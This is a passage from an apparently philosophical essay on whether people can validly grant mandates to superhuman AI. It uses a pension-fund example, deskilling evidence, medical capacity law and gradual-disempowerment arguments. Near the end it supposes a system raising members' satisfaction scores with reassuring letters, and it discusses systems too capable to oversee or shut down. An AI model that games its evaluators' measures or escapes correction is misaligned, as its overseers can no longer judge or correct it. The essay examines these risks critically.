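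Reviewing each step works only if the reviewers still judge it by standards they would have accepted at the start. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that people's values depend heavily on their culture, and that AI systems may come to produce and select much of that culture. The reviewers might then approve of a change because earlier changes had altered their values. Jacobs quotes two writers who compare psychoanalysis to religious conversion in this respect. A convert might imagine beforehand that he could always go back, but afterward he no longer wants to.

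### Losing the skill to review a mandate

Reviewers must also be able to tell whether the system is doing well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who regularly use AI become worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

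In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for detecting growths during colonoscopies. The tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from about the three months before the introduction with those from about the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

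| | Before AI, unassisted | After AI, unassisted | After AI, with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the tool caused the whole fall, then in about one of every 17 patients, doctors working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, found the results surprising and suspects that over-reliance on AI partly caused them.

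The study was observational, though, and the two groups of patients differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres with more room for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Patients examined without assistance were younger in the second period (median age 59, compared with 62), and doctors found adenomas more than twice as often in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients. More of the later patients were men, which would tend to raise the rate. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower, but the adjustment used only two age groups.

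Other results are also less clear than the headline figure. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences between the groups probably remain. She adds that the study did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which can affect how much they find.

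The rate with the tool is puzzling too. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. In Poland, doctors using the tool found them in 25.3 per cent, slightly less often than before they had the tool, though this difference could also be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the tool did less damage to the doctors' skills than the study suggests. Or the doctors may have lost so much skill that the tool only partly made up for it. Until someone runs a prospective trial, the study is a good reason to worry about deskilling but does not prove that it happened.

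If the effect is real, occasional practice may not be enough to prevent it. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI, and their rate still fell. The same could happen to the pension fund's human managers, even if the trustees had them run part of the fund without the system.

The trustees would also find it harder to notice the problem, because merger votes have no agreed measure of success, as colonoscopy does. The colonoscopy researchers also had records from before the tool arrived. The trustees may also lose skilled people without anyone getting worse at the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in training for any work they think AI will soon take over, so the next generation of fund managers may never learn the job.

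The trustees can appreciate this risk when they sign, because their advisers have warned them about it. The risk matters more at the review, since a board that appreciated the original mandate may not appreciate its renewal in year five. If the trustees can no longer evaluate the system without its help by then, a promise of review every five years protects the members much less than it seemed to.

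### A thousand small delegations

A principal could keep both its values and its skills and still end up in a very different situation, because other principals are also delegating. Kulveit and colleagues describe how many such decisions could gradually leave people with little influence over the economy, culture and government:

1. These systems serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
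2. They also depend on people's work. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumers' spending amounts to about 70 per cent.
3. As AI systems do more of this work, companies and governments need people less and have less reason to serve them. Some states that live on oil revenue already pay less attention to their citizens than states that depend on taxing them.
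4. Organizations that insist on strict human oversight lose out to competitors that do not, so even reluctant ones feel pressure to delegate.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies can use their profits to influence politics, and a state that supports people who no longer have jobs gains power over them.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system meets the goals its owner set. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as the result of many agents' actions, with no single agent or defining event to blame.

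An invented example shows why each principal might see almost nothing. Suppose that someone could measure people's influence over their society as a percentage, starting at 100. Each of 1,000 organizations then grants a mandate that lowers it by 0.05 percentage points. The first organization takes it from 100 to 99.95, which nobody would notice. Together they take away half:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 percentage points

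This sum assumes that the mandates do not affect one another. Each later mandate may do a little more damage if the early ones weaken people's ability to resist, or a little less if people notice what is happening and push back. Even a change of 0.1 per cent from one mandate to the next makes a large difference to the total.

| Effect of each mandate | Effect of the last one | Influence left at the end |
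| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.05 points | 0.05 points | 50% |
| 0.1 per cent larger than the one before | 0.14 points | 14% |
| 0.1 per cent smaller than the one before | 0.02 points | 68% |

The main dispute about gradual disempowerment is which of these patterns is more realistic. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks it is implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, since people organize, fight over new technologies and sometimes reverse a trend. They also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their influence to AI may rebel long before they lose much of it.

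Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies which profit from AI will use their money to weaken it, and that governments with AI-run security forces may be able to suppress protest before it has any effect. Both arguments are plausible, but they do not estimate how strong either kind of feedback is. They propose some measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but admit that there is often no outside standard to compare them with.

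Jedlička's objection makes the slide into powerlessness less certain, but the effects of a mandate are no easier to foresee. If he is right, the trustees also have to consider strikes, political conflict and sudden changes in the law, any of which could disrupt the fund as much as the system's own votes.

### What other principals will do

In the invented example, if one board refuses to sign while the other 999 go ahead, people's influence ends up at 50.05 per cent instead of 50. The board's own mandate therefore lowers that influence by 0.05 points, but this may not be all the trustees need to appreciate.

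What other funds do can also change the consequences of the trustees' own mandate. Suppose the board lets its investment staff go because it expects to hire replacements from another fund if it needs them. This plan is sensible if most funds keep their staff, but if all 1,000 funds have the same plan, there will be nobody to hire and the trustees will be unable to take the work back. A board that has not considered the other funds has misjudged its own position, even if it knows everything about its AI system.

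The trustees may also influence what others do. If a large fund's mandate pressures 20 competitors into signing similar ones, the loss from its decision is 21 × 0.05, or about 1 percentage point. For the managers of a leading AI laboratory, this effect could easily be larger than the direct one, since rival laboratories would have a strong reason to let their own systems build the next generation too.

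To appreciate a mandate, a principal must therefore take into account what others are likely to do, at least where their actions would affect its own prospects or result partly from its decision. A board can do this without forecasting every organization's behavior, by finding out how many funds are considering similar mandates and asking what would happen to its plans if most of them went ahead. Careful trustees could probably do enough to meet the criterion on the foreseeability reading.

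Each board can see that refusing would cost its fund some returns and preserve only 0.05 points of human influence, so it may still reasonably decide to sign. A legislature could decide about all 1,000 mandates together, although Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits in one country will do less good if other countries do not adopt them. Without such a decision, every board could meet the appreciation criterion for its own mandate, and people would still lose half their influence without anyone having authorized that loss.

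## Whether a criterion that everyone fails is void

Suppose that nobody can meet the appreciation criterion for the ten-year pension mandate. This is most plausible on the weaker imaginative reading, since nobody can form even a rough idea of living with outcomes that nobody can describe. A defender of the mandate can then call the criterion void, which could mean any of the following:

- The criterion is mistaken. A valid decision never required appreciation, and hospitals should stop asking for it too.
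- The criterion does not apply here. Patients need to appreciate an operation, but the validity of a mandate depends on something else.
- The criterion applies but settles nothing. The trustees fail it, and so does anyone who might decide for them, so their failure is no reason to take the decision away from them.

A defender who establishes only that the criterion settles nothing still has to admit that the trustees signed something they did not appreciate.

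Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, reject the whole capacity test for reasons unrelated to universal failure. They object that assessors usually demand more ability when more is at stake, so a finding of incapacity already includes a judgement about how much harm the patient may risk. Doctors therefore cannot, they argue, give that finding as their reason for overruling the patient. They would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a graded measure of ability, which doctors would weigh openly against the patient's well-being and values. If trustees had to meet a similar standard, their poor appreciation would no longer settle the matter alone, but it would still count against the mandate, so the defender needs a stronger argument.

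### Most adults, most of the time

Under the inclusivity constraint, an account of capacity must count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, violating this constraint is enough to rule out an account. If every adult on earth counts as incapable of granting a certain mandate under the appreciation criterion, it seems theorists have to reject the criterion.

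The usual test, which includes appreciation, meets the constraint for medical decisions. Fogal and Schwan cite a meta-analysis in which 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly adults lacked capacity to decide about treatment, compared with 26 per cent of medical inpatients and 68 per cent of patients with learning disabilities.

If everyone fails on one decision, that makes little difference here, because the constraint only concerns most decisions. Suppose each adult makes 100 important decisions a year, and one is a mandate to a superhuman system. If they all have capacity for the other 99, every adult meets the criterion for 99 per cent of these decisions.

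Assessors judge capacity one decision at a time because decisions differ in difficulty. Fogal and Schwan compare this to other abilities. Someone may be able to kick a football but not solve a Rubik's cube, and a patient may be able to reason about going home from hospital but not about the overall aims of treatment. Some tasks, such as lifting a lorry, are too difficult for everyone, but this is no reason to doubt the usual ways of finding out who can lift a suitcase.

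This reply depends on such mandates staying rare. If 60 of each adult's 100 decisions were superhuman mandates, everyone would count as incapable most of the time under the criterion. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson 2009) quotes the philosopher Daniel Wikler on a similar effect. Wikler observes that people with a mild intellectual disability may not seem slow to themselves on certain farms, but they do as soon as they move to the city. Their abilities haven't changed, but city life is more demanding. A society that delegated on a large scale could likewise make its members incapable of most of their decisions without any change in their minds. Read literally, the constraint would then require theorists to drop the criterion. It would be odd, though, if people could make a criterion void just by making more of the decisions for which they fail it.

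The reason for the constraint also fits the pension mandate badly. The Stanford entry bases the constraint on a commitment to restrict individual choice as little as possible, so that people can run their own lives, even if they harm themselves. The trustees are deciding for other people, so a rule that stopped them would restrict only what they can do in office. That is a much smaller loss of freedom than a patient suffers when doctors overrule her.

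### Who sets the pass mark

The defender may instead say that everyone fails because someone set the pass mark too high. The suspicion is reasonable, since people choose the pass marks in capacity tests. The MacArthur researchers chose their own cut-offs for impaired appreciation, and the review *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function* notes that the later MacArthur interviews have no specific cut-off between competence and incompetence.

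Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues (2007), in *Determining when impairment constitutes incapacity for informed consent in schizophrenia research*, looked for a cut-off score that would agree with expert judgement. They recorded interviews with 91 people who had severe mental illness, mostly schizophrenia, and 40 people without psychosis, to test whether each could consent to a particular trial of antipsychotic drugs. Psychiatrists experienced in assessing capacity then watched 101 of the recordings without seeing the scores, with three judging each person. By majority verdict, they found 25 people incapable and 76 capable.

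The appreciation part of the interview gives a score from 0 to 6. Kim and colleagues report how well each cut-off matched the psychiatrists' verdicts as proportions, which come to the following numbers of people:

| People fail if they score | Failures among the 25 judged incapable | Failures among the 76 judged capable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or less | 9 | 1 |
| 2 or less | 12 | 6 |
| 3 or less | 21 | 19 |
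| 4 or less | 23 | 34 |
| 5 or less | 24 | 55 |
| 6 or less | 25 | 76 |

No cut-off matches all of the psychiatrists' judgments. Raising it from 2 to 3 fails nine more people whom the psychiatrists judged incapable, but also 13 more whom they judged capable. The better choice depends on which mistake is worse, and that cannot be determined from the scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers might set a high cut-off for a risky trial with no likely benefit to participants, to exclude everyone who lacks capacity.

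The psychiatrists' judgments are an imperfect standard too. Pairs of psychiatrists agreed moderately to very well (kappas of 0.56 to 0.90). They also watched the same interviews that produced the scores, which may make the test look more accurate than it is. Kim and colleagues say there is no true "gold standard" for capacity and offer their method as a provisional one.

*Prevalence and correlates of adequate performance on a measure of abilities* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2007) shows how much the choice of standard matters. Dunn and colleagues told 91 patients about a hypothetical trial and tested them with the same instrument. The patients, who were not the same 91 as Kim's, were all aged 50 or over and had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Dunn and colleagues then applied three published standards to the same scores. Under the strictest standard, 57 per cent of the patients were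 classed as impaired, compared with 19 per cent under the next and 8 per cent under the most lenient.

Forty-five patients passed the most lenient standard and failed the strictest. Of these, 27 did badly on appreciation, and 18 of those 27 also did badly on reasoning. The two more lenient standards covered only understanding, so poor appreciation did not count against these patients. The choice of standard therefore determined the result for about half of the group.

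Since people choose thresholds, the defender can ask them to choose one the trustees would pass. Whether they should depends on why everyone fails. In the bottom row of the table everyone fails, and the cut-off is clearly to blame, because the psychiatrists judged 76 of those people capable. But universal failure could also be correct. The proportion of failing results that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

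where *p* is the proportion of people who really lack capacity, *s* is the chance that such a person fails the test, and *f* is the chance that a capable person fails it. Kim and colleagues give an example using the understanding part of the interview, with a cut-off of 21 out of 26. There, *s* is 0.88 and *f* is 0.316. If 10 per cent of people lack capacity, the formula gives 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.284), or about 24 per cent, so most of the people who fail are actually capable. If everyone lacks capacity, *p* is 1 and every failing result is correct, wherever the cut-off is.

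To tell which of these the trustees' case resembles, someone would need a value for *p* that did not come from the test. Kim and colleagues used psychiatrists, who knew what the drug trial involved and could see who had grasped it. A panel judging the trustees would not know what there was to grasp about year ten, so it could not tell whether the pass mark was too high or the trustees really lacked appreciation.

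A pass mark, even a lower one, separates people only if they differ in how much they understand. Scores in Kim's study ranged from 0 to 6, so each cut-off let a different group through. But nobody knows much more than anyone else about what ten years of the system's votes will do, so any pass mark for that part of the mandate will let through either nearly everyone or nearly no one. Choosing the pass mark therefore amounts to deciding whether people may grant such mandates at all.

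### When nobody can take over

When a patient fails a capacity test, the decision passes to a surrogate, as it did to the commissioner in Mary Northern's case. If no human can meet the appreciation criterion for the pension mandate, every possible surrogate fails it too. The trustees could pass the decision to the pensions regulator, and the regulator could pass it to the legislature, but whoever signed would still not appreciate what year ten would bring. The regulator or the legislature might have a better claim to decide for the public, but the appreciation criterion gives no reason to choose among the three.

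The following case best supports the view that the criterion settles nothing. Suppose a patient has a disease no doctor has seen before, and nobody has ever taken the only available drug. Neither she, her doctor, nor her brother can imagine the outcomes. Her failure is no reason to let her brother decide, and most people would leave the decision with her because it is her body and she will live with the result.

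The trustees cannot rely on the same reason, because most of the consequences will fall on other people. If appreciation cannot settle who should decide, the trustees need another claim to authority, such as the members' agreement or a law that gives boards this power. Many boards have some authority of this kind, but nobody who granted it had in mind ten years of voting by a superhuman AI.

Capacity tests also protect people. The Stanford entry calls it a moral failure to treat someone as capable when she isn't, because she then goes without protection. If there is a reasonably safe alternative, not going ahead can protect her even when nobody else is better placed to decide. The trustees could keep their human managers, and people have long experience of how human managers run pension funds. In that case, the fact that everyone fails the criterion is a reason not to sign.

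It is a much weaker reason if the alternative is bad. A fund that will become insolvent under its present managers harms its members by waiting, and the patient with the unknown disease may die without the drug. The trustees would then have to compare an outcome nobody can describe with a bad one that everybody can describe. The criterion gives no way to make that comparison. So it can count against a mandate without a surrogate, but how much depends on what would happen otherwise.

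The AI system is another candidate for surrogate. If it can foresee the effects of its votes better than any human, it seems to meet the usual description of someone who should take over. The article *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares rule by the wise with paternalism, argues that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge. But it adds that taking over is plausibly justified if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better, which may partly explain why adults can govern children. The difference in competence between a superhuman system and a board of trustees might be at least as large as that between adults and children.

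For the pension fund, this would mean the system decides whether to grant its own mandate, so the trustees would be relying on its judgement to establish that they could rely on its judgement. People would first have to make it the surrogate, but that is also a mandate to a superhuman system, and nobody could appreciate it either. They would also need to know that the system would make sufficiently better decisions for the members, not just that it could foresee more, because a surrogate with excellent foresight but different aims would be worse than a confused one.

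### Nobody can be required to do the impossible

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. A defender can turn this into an argument against the criterion:

1. If the trustees must appreciate the mandate, then they can.
2. Nobody can appreciate the mandate.
3. So it is false that the trustees must appreciate it.

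The trouble is the word "must", which has to mean a duty in the first premise because the principle is about duties. But appreciation is a condition for having the power to make a valid decision. People can lack a power without having done anything wrong, and a condition can be impossible to meet. For example, a seller can pass on only what he owns. If a man sells a stranger the Pole Star, the stranger gets nothing, because nobody owns it. The man never had a duty to own the star, and the impossibility of owning it does not make the sale valid.

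Medicine also has requirements that some people cannot meet. An unconscious patient cannot consent to an operation, but her inability to consent does not count as consent. Surgeons who operate anyway need another justification, such as an emergency.

Even if the criterion did impose a duty not to sign without appreciating the mandate, the trustees could always fulfil it by not signing. Similarly, an airline might forbid its pilots to land unless they can see the runway. In thick fog no pilot can meet that condition, but the rule is not void, because the pilots can obey it by flying to another airport.

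The defender's argument is much stronger if every airport has fog. A pilot must land somewhere before the fuel runs out, so no pilot could obey a rule that forbids every landing. The trustees also have to do something with the fund. If they could not appreciate any way of running it for ten years, they could not have a duty to avoid every option they fail to appreciate, because "ought implies can." The criterion could not then govern that choice by itself.

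How close the trustees are to this position depends partly on what other funds do. At present they can form a fair idea of what ten more years with human managers would be like. But if most other funds give similar mandates to AI, nobody can describe the economy of year ten, whatever this board does, so the results of keeping human managers become hard to foresee too. That option would still be easier to appreciate in one respect, since the fund's own staff would keep their skills and the board could change its mind. But the more widely people delegate, the less the criterion helps a cautious board choose between the options.

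### *Bell v Tavistock*

English judges have considered whether a whole class of people could fail a test of this kind. In the 1980s, the House of Lords held in *Gillick* that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctors propose, which lawyers call Gillick competence.

In *Quincy Bell and A v Tavistock and Portman NHS Trust and others* (2020), a former patient who regretted her treatment and the mother of another child brought a High Court claim about puberty blockers. Doctors prescribed these drugs, which suppress the physical changes of puberty, to some children with gender dysphoria (distress related to a mismatch between a person's sex at birth and their gender identity). The claimants argued that nobody under 18 could validly consent to the drugs, so a court should have to approve every prescription.

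The High Court rejected that claim. But it listed eight things that a child under 16 would have to understand, including the possible effects of later treatment on fertility and relationships, the unknown physical consequences of the drugs, and the uncertain evidence for the treatment. It thought a child of 13 or under was highly unlikely ever to be competent to consent, and was very doubtful about children of 14 and 15.

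Part of the High Court's reasoning resembles the imaginative reading. In a passage quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Puberty Blocking* (2020), the court said that no age-appropriate explanation could tell many of these children what losing their fertility or full sexual function might mean to them in later life. It suggested that competence might be impossible to achieve where the consequences are profound and to a material degree unknown, "however much information and supportive discussion is undertaken". Unknown consequences have the opposite effect on the foreseeability test, which they make easier to pass. The court's own list was less demanding, since a child could satisfy the items about unknown consequences and uncertain evidence by understanding that the consequences are unknown and the evidence is uncertain.

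The judges did not treat the test as void, even though almost every younger child would fail it. They expected somebody else to decide, and suggested that doctors bring such cases to court. Soon afterwards, in the High Court's *AB v CD & Ors*, Mrs Justice Lieven, who had been one of the three judges in *Bell*, considered whether parents could decide. According to the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Bell and A v Tavistock and Portman NHS Trust and others*, she held that parents could consent to puberty blockers for their child without going to court, unless they were overriding the child's wishes. The surrogate problem did not arise, because parents would have no difficulty understanding the consequences, even if their children might.

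The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's ruling in *Bell v Tavistock* (2021). It set aside the declaration containing the list and held that the High Court should not have given its guidance about ages, for several reasons:

- Under *Gillick*, doctors decide whether a particular child is competent, and judges do not.
- The High Court had no particular child's case before it, so it was in no position to generalize about what children of different ages can understand.
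- Its list treated disputed claims as settled facts. For example, it stated that the "vast majority" of patients on puberty blockers go on to cross-sex hormones, whereas the clinic's evidence put the proportion at more than half, and the two sides disagreed about why.
- The guidance would in practice deny treatment to many patients, because going to court takes time and money, and it paid too little attention to the role of parents.

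The Court of Appeal left doctors to decide in each case whether a child under 16 can understand the treatment. It said the doctors must satisfy themselves that the child and the parents "appreciate the short and long-term implications". So it kept the criterion but rejected the High Court's prediction about who would meet it. The ruling gives little support to a defender who thinks a test must be mistaken if a whole class fails it, since neither court reasoned that way.

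"Nobody can appreciate a superhuman mandate" is a general claim about a whole class of people, made without examining any particular person. The Court of Appeal rejected a claim of that sort about children, which is awkward for critics of such mandates. Under the same approach, a critic should examine what the trustees on a particular board actually grasp about a particular mandate. For the one-week mail mandate, they would probably grasp nearly everything that matters.

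Assessing people individually would achieve less for the pension fund than it does for children. Children of the same age differ in what they can understand, so a doctor who talks to a particular child learns something that the child's age does not reveal. The trustees struggle with year ten mainly because they lack knowledge that everyone else lacks too. Interviewing each trustee could show who had listened to the advisers, but not who could imagine an outcome that no adviser had been able to describe.

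## Whether every such delegation is invalid

If the appreciation criterion still holds even though everyone fails it, then perhaps nobody can validly authorize a system more capable than people are. Even with the pension trustees' signatures, the system would have no more right to cast the fund's votes than a stranger who had stolen the paperwork. The mandate would be invalid even if every vote turned out well, just as a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation cures her.

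The best-known opponents of superhuman AI make a more limited claim. They want to stop companies from building the most powerful systems until certain conditions are met, and their arguments rest on the danger at least as much as on consent.

### The campaign against superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to block systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He would allow what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three traits at that level. To enforce this, he proposes that governments count and cap the computing power companies use to train and run AI.

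His main reasons concern danger. He doubts that people can control something they can neither understand nor predict, and he expects serious harm even from a perfectly obedient system, because it would concentrate power and could drive rival countries to war. He also thinks the authority to build AI that is less like a tool, which people may one day choose to do, belongs to humanity as a whole. He wants that irreversible decision made deliberately, not left to a race between companies and nations.

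The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* makes a similar demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports over 133,000 signatories.

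The statement is less restrictive than the argument from appreciation. Its prohibition could eventually be lifted, whereas nobody could ever authorize a superhuman system if the argument were sound. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it is a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Scientists could agree that a system was controllable even if nobody could describe the world it would produce in ten years. The statement also covers only systems that outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so it would not apply to a pension system that was superhuman only at investing and voting shares.

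*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a US poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone who did not choose the status quo, so 64 per cent is a better measure of support for the statement's first condition. Aguirre said that the institute had asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that no developer had done so, but the poll covered only Americans.

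Rost cites Aguirre among researchers who think it is impermissible to impose superintelligence on people without humanity's explicit consent. Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict all of a smarter system's decisions seems to strengthen this view, since people who cannot know what they are agreeing to may be unable to consent even if asked. He adds that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. But people often agree to unpredictable things, so unpredictability alone does not make their consent invalid.

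### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

A homeowner can let a builder knock down her own house but not her neighbour's, however well she appreciates the consequences. Similarly, the owner of the mail in the one-week mandate is mostly accepting risks to herself, while the pension trustees are partly accepting risks for other people. If the fund's votes close a port, the dockworkers lose their jobs without having agreed to anything.

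One complaint about the pension mandate is therefore that the trustees do not appreciate it. A separate complaint is that many of the people it affects never consented to it, and this would remain true even if the trustees could foresee everything.

Asking everyone would not solve the problem. Suppose the mandate affects 100,000 people, and each of them is 99.99 per cent likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is

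0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. If a single refusal could block the mandate, it would almost certainly fail. The same rule would block most new roads and taxes. It would also stop human fund managers from voting for the merger that closes the port, which they may legally do today without asking the dockworkers.

Authority over other people therefore has to come from something besides the consent of each of them, such as a law passed by a legislature they can vote out. The statement's authors seem to accept this, since they ask for strong public support and not unanimity. A critic of superhuman mandates can also accept it and still argue for invalidity:

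1. Anyone who exposes many others to serious and lasting consequences needs their consent, or else an authority over them that they have good reason to accept.
2. Nobody can get the consent of everyone whom a large mandate affects.
3. Trustees, managers and legislatures have authority to delegate such decisions only if someone can judge the delegate's work and correct it.
4. Nobody can do this for a system far more capable than people are.
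5. So nobody can validly authorize such a system to make decisions with serious and lasting consequences for others.

This argument is better than the original because it does not depend on what the trustees can imagine when they sign. It also does not invalidate the mail mandate. Its weak points are the claims that delegation requires continuing oversight and that nobody can oversee a superhuman system.

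### Agreements that do not bind however capable the person is

The law already refuses to enforce some agreements for reasons unrelated to appreciation. A court would not enforce a capable adult's contract to sell herself into slavery, even if she knew exactly what her life would be like. The usual philosophical explanation is that other people respect her agreements because they respect her freedom to run her own life, which this agreement would permanently end.

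Medical research has limits of this kind too. An ethics committee can turn down a study because its risks are too high, even if the volunteers are well informed, have all four abilities usually required for consent, and want to take part.

These precedents are useful to critics because a defender cannot answer them by showing that the trustees appreciate the mandate. They apply best to mandates that people cannot take back. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. People could restructure the oversight of a human institution or replace its officials, but if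 the domination comes from the gap in ability, no such reform will remove it.

The mail mandate is unlike the slavery contract because it ends after a week and the owner can stop it sooner. The pension mandate falls between the two. It lasts ten years, and although a legislature could cancel it sooner, that power is of little use if nobody else can run the fund. Rost similarly argues that formal powers to override an AI system do not help people who lack the practical ability to use them. The mandate to build the next AI system comes closest to the slavery contract if the new system would be too capable for anyone to shut down.

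Irreversibility alone does not make a decision invalid. A government that floods a valley to build a reservoir cannot restore the villages, but it may have had the right to build the dam, and its citizens can still vote on later ones. The slavery contract is worse because the person gives up her power to make later decisions. So the precedents support a rule against permanently giving up control, but not one against every mandate to a superhuman system.

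### Permission without much knowledge

A defender can also deny that a valid authorization requires appreciation. When a man hires a lawyer for a complicated tax dispute, he may have no idea what she will file or how the court will react. His permission still seems valid, because he knows that he is letting her act for him, that he could have said no, and roughly what she will be doing. Jacobs's example of paying to roll an unfamiliar die makes a similar point about permission. If a valid decision requires only this kind of knowledge, every trustee can meet the standard.

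However, a standard this low would have let Mary Northern refuse her operation, since she knew what the surgeons wanted to do and that she could say no. To explain why the judges found her incapable, a defender has to add at least the belief reading of appreciation. This addition weakens the defender's position little, because trustees can pass that test without knowing what will happen by year ten.

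The defender could also judge the delegation less by what the signer knows and more by how the parties treated each other. Suppose someone buys a locked box that neither she nor the seller has opened. She cannot appreciate what she is getting, but the sale seems fair if the seller hid nothing, put no pressure on her and asked a reasonable price. Similarly, the developer of the pension system could rely on the trustees' signatures if it told them everything it knows, including how little it knows about year ten, but not if it hid a dangerous test result.

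This explains well why the trustees could not later complain that the developer had wronged them. It explains less well why the dockworkers could not complain, because a fair deal between two parties does not permit either of them to harm a third.

The law could also accept that the trustees' consent is weak and impose duties on whoever relies on it. People already click to accept software terms they have not read. A law could treat the click as permission for ordinary uses of their data while forbidding uses they would not expect. Aguirre proposes two duties that could work this way, although he does not present them as a theory of consent. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. AI assistants would have a fiduciary duty to their users, so they would have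 to put users' interests above those of the company that provides the assistant.

In the pension fund case, strict liability would let the dockworkers claim compensation without showing that the trustees foresaw the closure. It would also give the developer a financial reason to investigate risks that the trustees could not find. But someone would have to establish that the fund's votes closed the port, which might be very difficult after hundreds of votes and ten years of changes in the industry. Compensation also cannot restore people's lost influence over their society. The fiduciary duty could even make things worse for the dockworkers, since a system loyal only to pensioners would close the port if this paid for better pensions.

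These replies refute the claim that ignorance makes every authorization invalid. People can validly take risks with their own affairs while knowing very little, provided they accept how little they know. But none of the replies justifies giving the trustees authority over people who are not party to the agreement.

### Authority based on good results

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a theory that might. As Rost explains it, Raz's "service conception" holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, a ship's captain doesn't have to know why a harbour pilot turns where he does to follow his directions. She already has reason to avoid the rocks, and the pilot helps her do so better than she could alone.

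The trustees likewise have reason to pay the pensions and to avoid needless harm to other people. If the system does both better than they can, they have a reason to follow its decisions. The trustees do not have to imagine year ten, and the dockworkers do not have to consent. But the system must also help the dockworkers act on reasons they have. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority.

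But Raz's theory requires that people can still judge the authority's record for themselves, as the captain can by seeing whether her ship hits the rocks. Rost thinks, for two reasons, that people could no longer do this if the gap in ability were large enough.

The system is hard to judge partly because it changes the world against which people would measure it. Suppose employment in shipping falls by 8 per cent over the ten years. The trustees need to know how far it would have fallen under human managers. If it would have fallen by 12 per cent, the system may have saved jobs. The trustees could look at funds that kept human managers, but the system's votes have affected those funds as well, and there may be few of them left.

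The other reason is that the system can anticipate how people will judge it. If the trustees rely on a survey of members' satisfaction, the system might raise the score by sending members reassuring letters. The trustees could choose a better measure, but they would need to know whether it measured what the members care about, and Rost points out that the system may be the only one able to tell them.

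Central banks are a useful contrast, since they are independent and most citizens could not do their work. Rost describes three ways of holding them to account: they publish minutes and hold press conferences, their leaders have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians decide whom to appoint next. Legislators can use these powers because they have their own economists, and anyone can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. If one safeguard is weak, the others may still work.

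Rost argues that with a superintelligent system all three would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the system does. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one serious failure in ten. If they are independent, all three miss the same failure with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in a thousand times. If they all depend on the same missing ability, they will miss the same failures, and the probability could be as high as one in ten.

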